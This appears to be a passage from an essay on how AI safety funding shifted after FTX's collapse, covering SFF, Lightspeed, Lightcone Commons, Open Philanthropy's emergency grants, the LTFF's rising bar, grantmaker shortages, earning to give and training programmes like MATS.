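Some organisations that FTX had funded appear among the grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The clearest candidate for a move from FTX to SFF is the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million from FTX. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) does not list it, but a year later SFF's evaluators recommended $893,000 for it.

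Other cases look less like moves from the Future Fund to these funders. The Alignment Research Center, Lightcone and projects of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative all received recommendations in the second round of 2022, but applications for that round closed before FTX failed. The bankruptcy may have affected how much they got, but it can't be why they applied. Lionel Levine and Thomas Kwa, who were among the smaller Future Fund grantees, don't appear by name in the combined SFF and Lightspeed list for late 2023.

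Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, were both new projects in 2023. Apollo raised money from Open Philanthropy, SFF, Lightspeed and Manifund in its first year. This suggests that applicants tried every funder at once rather than one after another. The LTFF also applied for funding, and SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $760,000 for it in late 2023.

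Much less of the money was new than one might expect from the number of funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributed the whole $9.62 million in Lightspeed grants to Tallinn. SFF's own round for the same half-year had one funder besides Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, which contributed about $1.5 million. SFF set its grant amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid paying twice for the same project. The combined total was almost the same as in the first half of the year, when Lightspeed had not made any grants, so Lightspeed seems to have changed who got Tallinn's money more than how much he gave.

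Manifund brought in $1.5 million from a new source, an anonymous donor. But it funded the smaller regranting budgets, about $400,000 in total, mainly from an SFF grant. Some of the money for Timaeus's first grant therefore probably came from SFF.

Tallinn's giving did rise, however, and SFF's total grew by about $24 million between 2022 and 2023, similar to what the Future Fund gave to AI safety in 2022. This largely filled the gap in dollars for a year, although some of SFF's money went to other causes and the Future Fund had planned to keep giving. SFF's total then fell back to about $24 million in 2024.

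### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which builds on the software behind SFF and Lightspeed and is open to any large donor. Donors can fund projects directly or defer to evaluators, and nobody can veto a grant someone else wants to make. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If donors with $10 million and $5 million both want to give a project its first $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. If only the smaller donor thinks the project should get $120,000, that donor pays the last $30,000 alone.

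Tentative pledges for the first round totalled about $24 million, according to Lightcone Commons. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors pledged at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund pledged about $2 million each. According to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, applications closed on 23 August and funders have since settled the first round's grants. The platform plans a new round every three months.

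Tallinn pledged about two-fifths of the money, so Lightcone Commons depends on him much less than Lightspeed did. But its funders could still run short of money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI companies. One commenter thought there was at least a 10% chance that those companies would lose most of their value or revenue within two years.

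## What the higher bar meant for researchers and their careers

In the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD at the University of Cambridge in October 2022. He expected a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover annual tuition of about £27,000 and a stipend of £18,000, but the money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. His subject was the philosophy of computer science, and nothing in the article connects it to AI safety, so the case is better evidence of how the collapse could affect one person's career than of what the field lost.

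A student in the United States who had received more than $150,000 and was trying to return it told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received $10,000 to $50,000 each, judging by the numbers in online groups. That estimate seems high for a fund that had made 262 grants and investments in total by mid-June 2022, though organisations it supported may have passed money on to students.

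### Emergency money

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, along with a form for requesting help. People could apply if the Future Fund had not fully paid them, if they wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors, or if the collapse had otherwise disrupted their funding. One applicant said the form asked only for material they had already sent to the Future Fund.

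Open Philanthropy promised to try to answer urgent requests quickly, but it would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to raise. It warned that a sizeable fraction of requests might not meet that standard, though it planned to give some weight to the benefits of stability. When a reader suggested guaranteeing grantees against clawbacks, a staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer that.

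Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees. It categorised the grant as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so it was presumably trying to keep the grantees in the field. The money would have covered about 22 people at $34,600 each, the LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023. Open Philanthropy lists grants to organisations that applied through the same call separately, so its total support was larger.

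Nonlinear, the organisation behind the Nonlinear Network, offered smaller and faster help. Future Fund grantees who needed less than $10,000 to get by could apply through a ten-minute form. The money came from Nonlinear's staff and from people earning to give. Nonlinear had a small budget, and it later closed applications and referred applicants to Open Philanthropy, SFF and other funders.

### From too few projects to too little money

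People who had never held a Future Fund grant felt the change more slowly. John Wentworth, then living on an LTFF grant, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had told him for years that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left over. He wrote that this had reversed in the previous month or two.

Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants received a very large number of applications and that the LTFF couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make. The LTFF's own figures, published the next month, support the second claim. A reader objected that the fund's website showed $2 million in the bank, but Linch Zhang replied that the fund had already promised part of this money to grantees and was still giving out more each month than it received.

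The reversal mattered most to people starting out. Training programmes and study stipends give funders with spare money more researchers to support, but when money is short, each new researcher competes with existing ones for the same grants. Wentworth therefore thought that upskilling grants, which pay people to study or practise before they get a job in AI safety, now made much less sense to grantmakers. He also thought that earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income, might become useful again if the shortage lasted. A commenter replied that it could be useful even if the shortage ended, because a donor could invest during the good years and give in the next shortage.

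Wentworth also suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less. One person who received a rejection email from Lightspeed said the round's 600 applicants had asked for about $150 million in total, an average of $250,000 each. Requests from organisations will have raised that average, but Lightspeed's median grant was about $55,000, so some applicants could probably have asked for less.

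The LTFF fairly regularly offered people less than they had requested. A 20% cut makes a grant 25% better value per dollar, which could lift a narrowly rejected proposal over the bar. But many applicants had other options, and the fund found that these often made a 20% cut unattractive.

Several people replied to Wentworth with their own explanations. One dated the shortage to FTX's collapse, but attributed it mainly to the people whom the Future Fund's money, and the expectation of more, had drawn into the field, rather than to projects that FTX had abandoned. When the fund closed, these people stayed and applied elsewhere, alongside organisations trying to replace lost grants. Other commenters had joined the growing number of applicants for different reasons. One had left Waymo and another had left Amazon, both after layoffs at those companies, and the one from Amazon said the release of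 GPT-4 in March 2023 had made AI safety seem more urgent.

Someone at FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, wrote in a reply that it could "definitely use more funding". They still preferred hiring a strong researcher to having that researcher earn money and donate it, but said the comparison was much closer than it used to be. They also thought organisations had grown careless with cash. For example, moving $1 million from an account that paid no interest to a fund paying 5% would bring in $50,000 a year, almost as much as the median Lightspeed grant.

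### Open Philanthropy's shortage of grantmakers

Commenters disagreed about whether money was the problem. One had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference, and they said they had too few qualified people to give the money out fast enough. Another found this hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's decision to raise its bar, which seemed like something a funder short of money would do.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller account that September in a reply to the post *There should be more AI safety orgs*. The post argued that far more people should have the option of working in the field, which it estimated had 100 to 500 full-time staff. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and knew of many projects it would be excited to fund, including upskilling grants. But she was the only person there working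 mainly on technical research grants, and she had no team, though one colleague was due to join in October. She had not invited open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

Open Philanthropy was growing fast overall. Alexander Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it had hired 38 people since its previous annual review. But its technical AI safety team had shrunk. According to Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, the team had three people by about 2021, and all three left that year. Holden Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, until Cotra took over in late 2022.

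Cotra took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants just as FTX failed, and she spent her time until about late January 2023 on Future Fund grantees, most of them academics. The collapse therefore took up the time of Open Philanthropy's only specialist in technical grants, in addition to any effect it had on the supply of money. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023. She thought the total could easily double with more staff.

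Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team there, agreed that a lack of staff had limited grants too much. But when he and his colleagues looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. This suggests that the staff shortage did less damage to the strongest projects than Cotra's account implies. It may still have hurt people who needed a year of training before they had a project.

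Staff and money can both be short at the same time because small grants take a lot of work to assess. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 50 proposals a year. It can give away $25 million if each proposal asks for $500,000, but only $1.7 million if each asks for $34,600. A funder with more money than its staff can give away will therefore tend to look at large proposals first and leave small ones to others.

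Small grants in AI safety came mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had part-time managers and little money. One commenter on Wentworth's post counted 53 AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and 135 from the LTFF, averaging $38,000. The commenter concluded that a well-known organisation might get $1 million more easily than an individual could get $10,000. Another reader thought it mattered more whether the grantmakers already knew the applicant. Either explanation would put recent graduates at a disadvantage, since they usually want small grants and few grantmakers have heard of them.

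In addition to having a higher bar, Open Philanthropy could have been short of staff. A proposal good enough to clear the bar could still wait because nobody had time to read it.

### Who was closest to the bar

The clearest evidence of how the higher bar affected researchers comes from Linch Zhang, who described a common type of application in the Long-Term Future Fund's post on marginal grants. A student or recent graduate of a top university asks for 6 to 12 months of funding to do research, take an introductory course in AI safety, or read widely before choosing a career. The applicant has joined local effective altruism groups and shows above-average but not exceptional ability. Sometimes a fairly prominent researcher is mentoring them and likes the project, but the fund's managers don't.

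Zhang thought the median application from a promising beginner without a track record would have been just above the LTFF's bar before November 2022 and a bit below the new bar set after that. So these beginners were among the first to miss out when the LTFF responded to the fall in longtermist money. By August 2023, when Zhang was writing, the bar had risen again and they were further below it.

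The post also discouraged at least one reader, who concluded that their work was probably not worth funding and that they might do better to earn money and donate it. Zhang had wanted to inform donors, and had warned applicants against reshaping their proposals to match the examples.

In Zhang and Parikh's appeal for donations, Oliver Habryka said that applications from graduates of the SERI MATS mentoring programme (now MATS) who wanted to continue their projects were better than usual and very time-sensitive. He expected larger funders to step in by December, but that would have been too late for some graduates, who couldn't wait months for an income. The LTFF had given the programme $316,000 to train researchers and was now struggling to fund their further work.

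The fictionalised applications that narrowly missed funding, published by the LTFF in November 2023, include people at several career stages. A software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000 for six months to move into technical AI safety, half of what he used to earn. A recent Cambridge master's graduate asked for $7,000 to live on for four months while preparing a paper on how AI systems can learn social norms. Another researcher, who had done fairly well with a smaller LTFF grant, wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models. The last case is the most worrying for anyone planning a career, because the researcher missed out despite those earlier results.

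It is harder to establish what rejected applicants did instead. One person who replied to Wentworth had tried to join established organisations and to get money for independent research, but ended up at a company that works on making AI more capable. Another had decided to stop looking for funding and treat research as a volunteer project for at least six months. Two comments aren't enough to tell how common either outcome was, but both are plausible results of turning away people who could get other jobs.

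### The case for earning to give

The collapse made donations more valuable, but it also discredited Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known person who had set out to earn money to give it away. 80,000 Hours (2023) said it regretted featuring him as a positive example of earning to give.

Writing in a personal capacity in March 2023, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that extra money for the causes effective altruists support had become about twice as valuable since the previous summer. He saw little in the FTX affair that counted against ordinary earning to give, such as working as a software engineer and donating part of the salary. But he had become more sceptical of encouraging people to aim to make billions, partly because so much would then depend on one person.

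He also thought it had become a worse idea to depend on effective altruism financially, for example by having no skills that other employers want. That is sensible advice for someone living on one small grant at a time, but following it slows entry into the field, since keeping another career open leaves less time to build a record in AI safety.

In 2021 Todd compared the value of working in the field with the value of donating to it. He wrote that he would typically prefer one more person in certain important roles to a new donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. His estimate assumed that funders had more money than good uses for it. Wentworth thought that assumption was right in 2021 but no longer held. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, recommended earning to give to people who could donate roughly $200,000 a year or more. It had also been surprised by the number of good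 applications to its 2023 summer fellowship.

Donating looked best compared with doing research in the autumn of 2023, when Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that others gave the LTFF. With that match, a software engineer who donated $35,000 could pay for about three average grants. The engineer deserves credit for between one and three of them, because Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its share on something else. Even one grant a year is a fair return on part of a salary, though a researcher good enough to clear the higher bar probably still did more by staying in research.

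### Starting out in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Wentworth's diagnosis had reversed again, at least for large funders. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated, with low confidence and after 20 minutes' work, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were assessing AI safety grants. Together they had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected more than $1 billion in 2026. He had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that might well have cleared the bar fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Hazell was trying to recruit grantmakers, but his account of the backlog is first-hand and closely resembles Cotra's from 2023.

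Larger budgets at major funders don't necessarily help newcomers. Coefficient Giving had recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time seeking out founders and designing projects themselves. This may well produce better grants, but it could make funding harder to get for people grantmakers don't know. The Future Fund had used regrantors to find such people.

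Individuals can apply elsewhere, including to Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding programme and to the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor. That fund's grants typically start at $10,000, so a request like the Cambridge graduate's for $7,000 would be unusually small.

Training programmes now handle much more of the selection. MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, quoted by Hazell, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort. The LTFF accepted 19.3% of applications even in its tight year from May 2023. The rates aren't directly comparable, since many people may apply to MATS without expecting to get in, but first paid opportunities are clearly still very competitive.

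MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is an encouraging result for the people MATS admits, though many of them might have succeeded anyway. The figure excludes applicants MATS turned away, and because it combines all years, it doesn't show what happened to the graduates who were waiting for LTFF money in August 2023.

Coefficient Giving has also been trying to bring in other donors. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that a wider range of funders would make the field more resilient and let researchers explore more directions. More funders could especially help beginners, because a small donor who knows an applicant personally can fund them without waiting for a large foundation's staff.

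People who hold shares in AI companies are one possible source of such money. After Todd published a list of AI safety giving opportunities following SFF's 2024 round, one reader said it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so they could donate quickly. That would cover nearly six grants of the LTFF's old average size. The reader sold through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which shareholders can sell some of their shares, and said OpenAI held one every year or two. Donations that depend on such sales are likely to come in bursts, which is a problem for researchers who live on consecutive six-month stipends.
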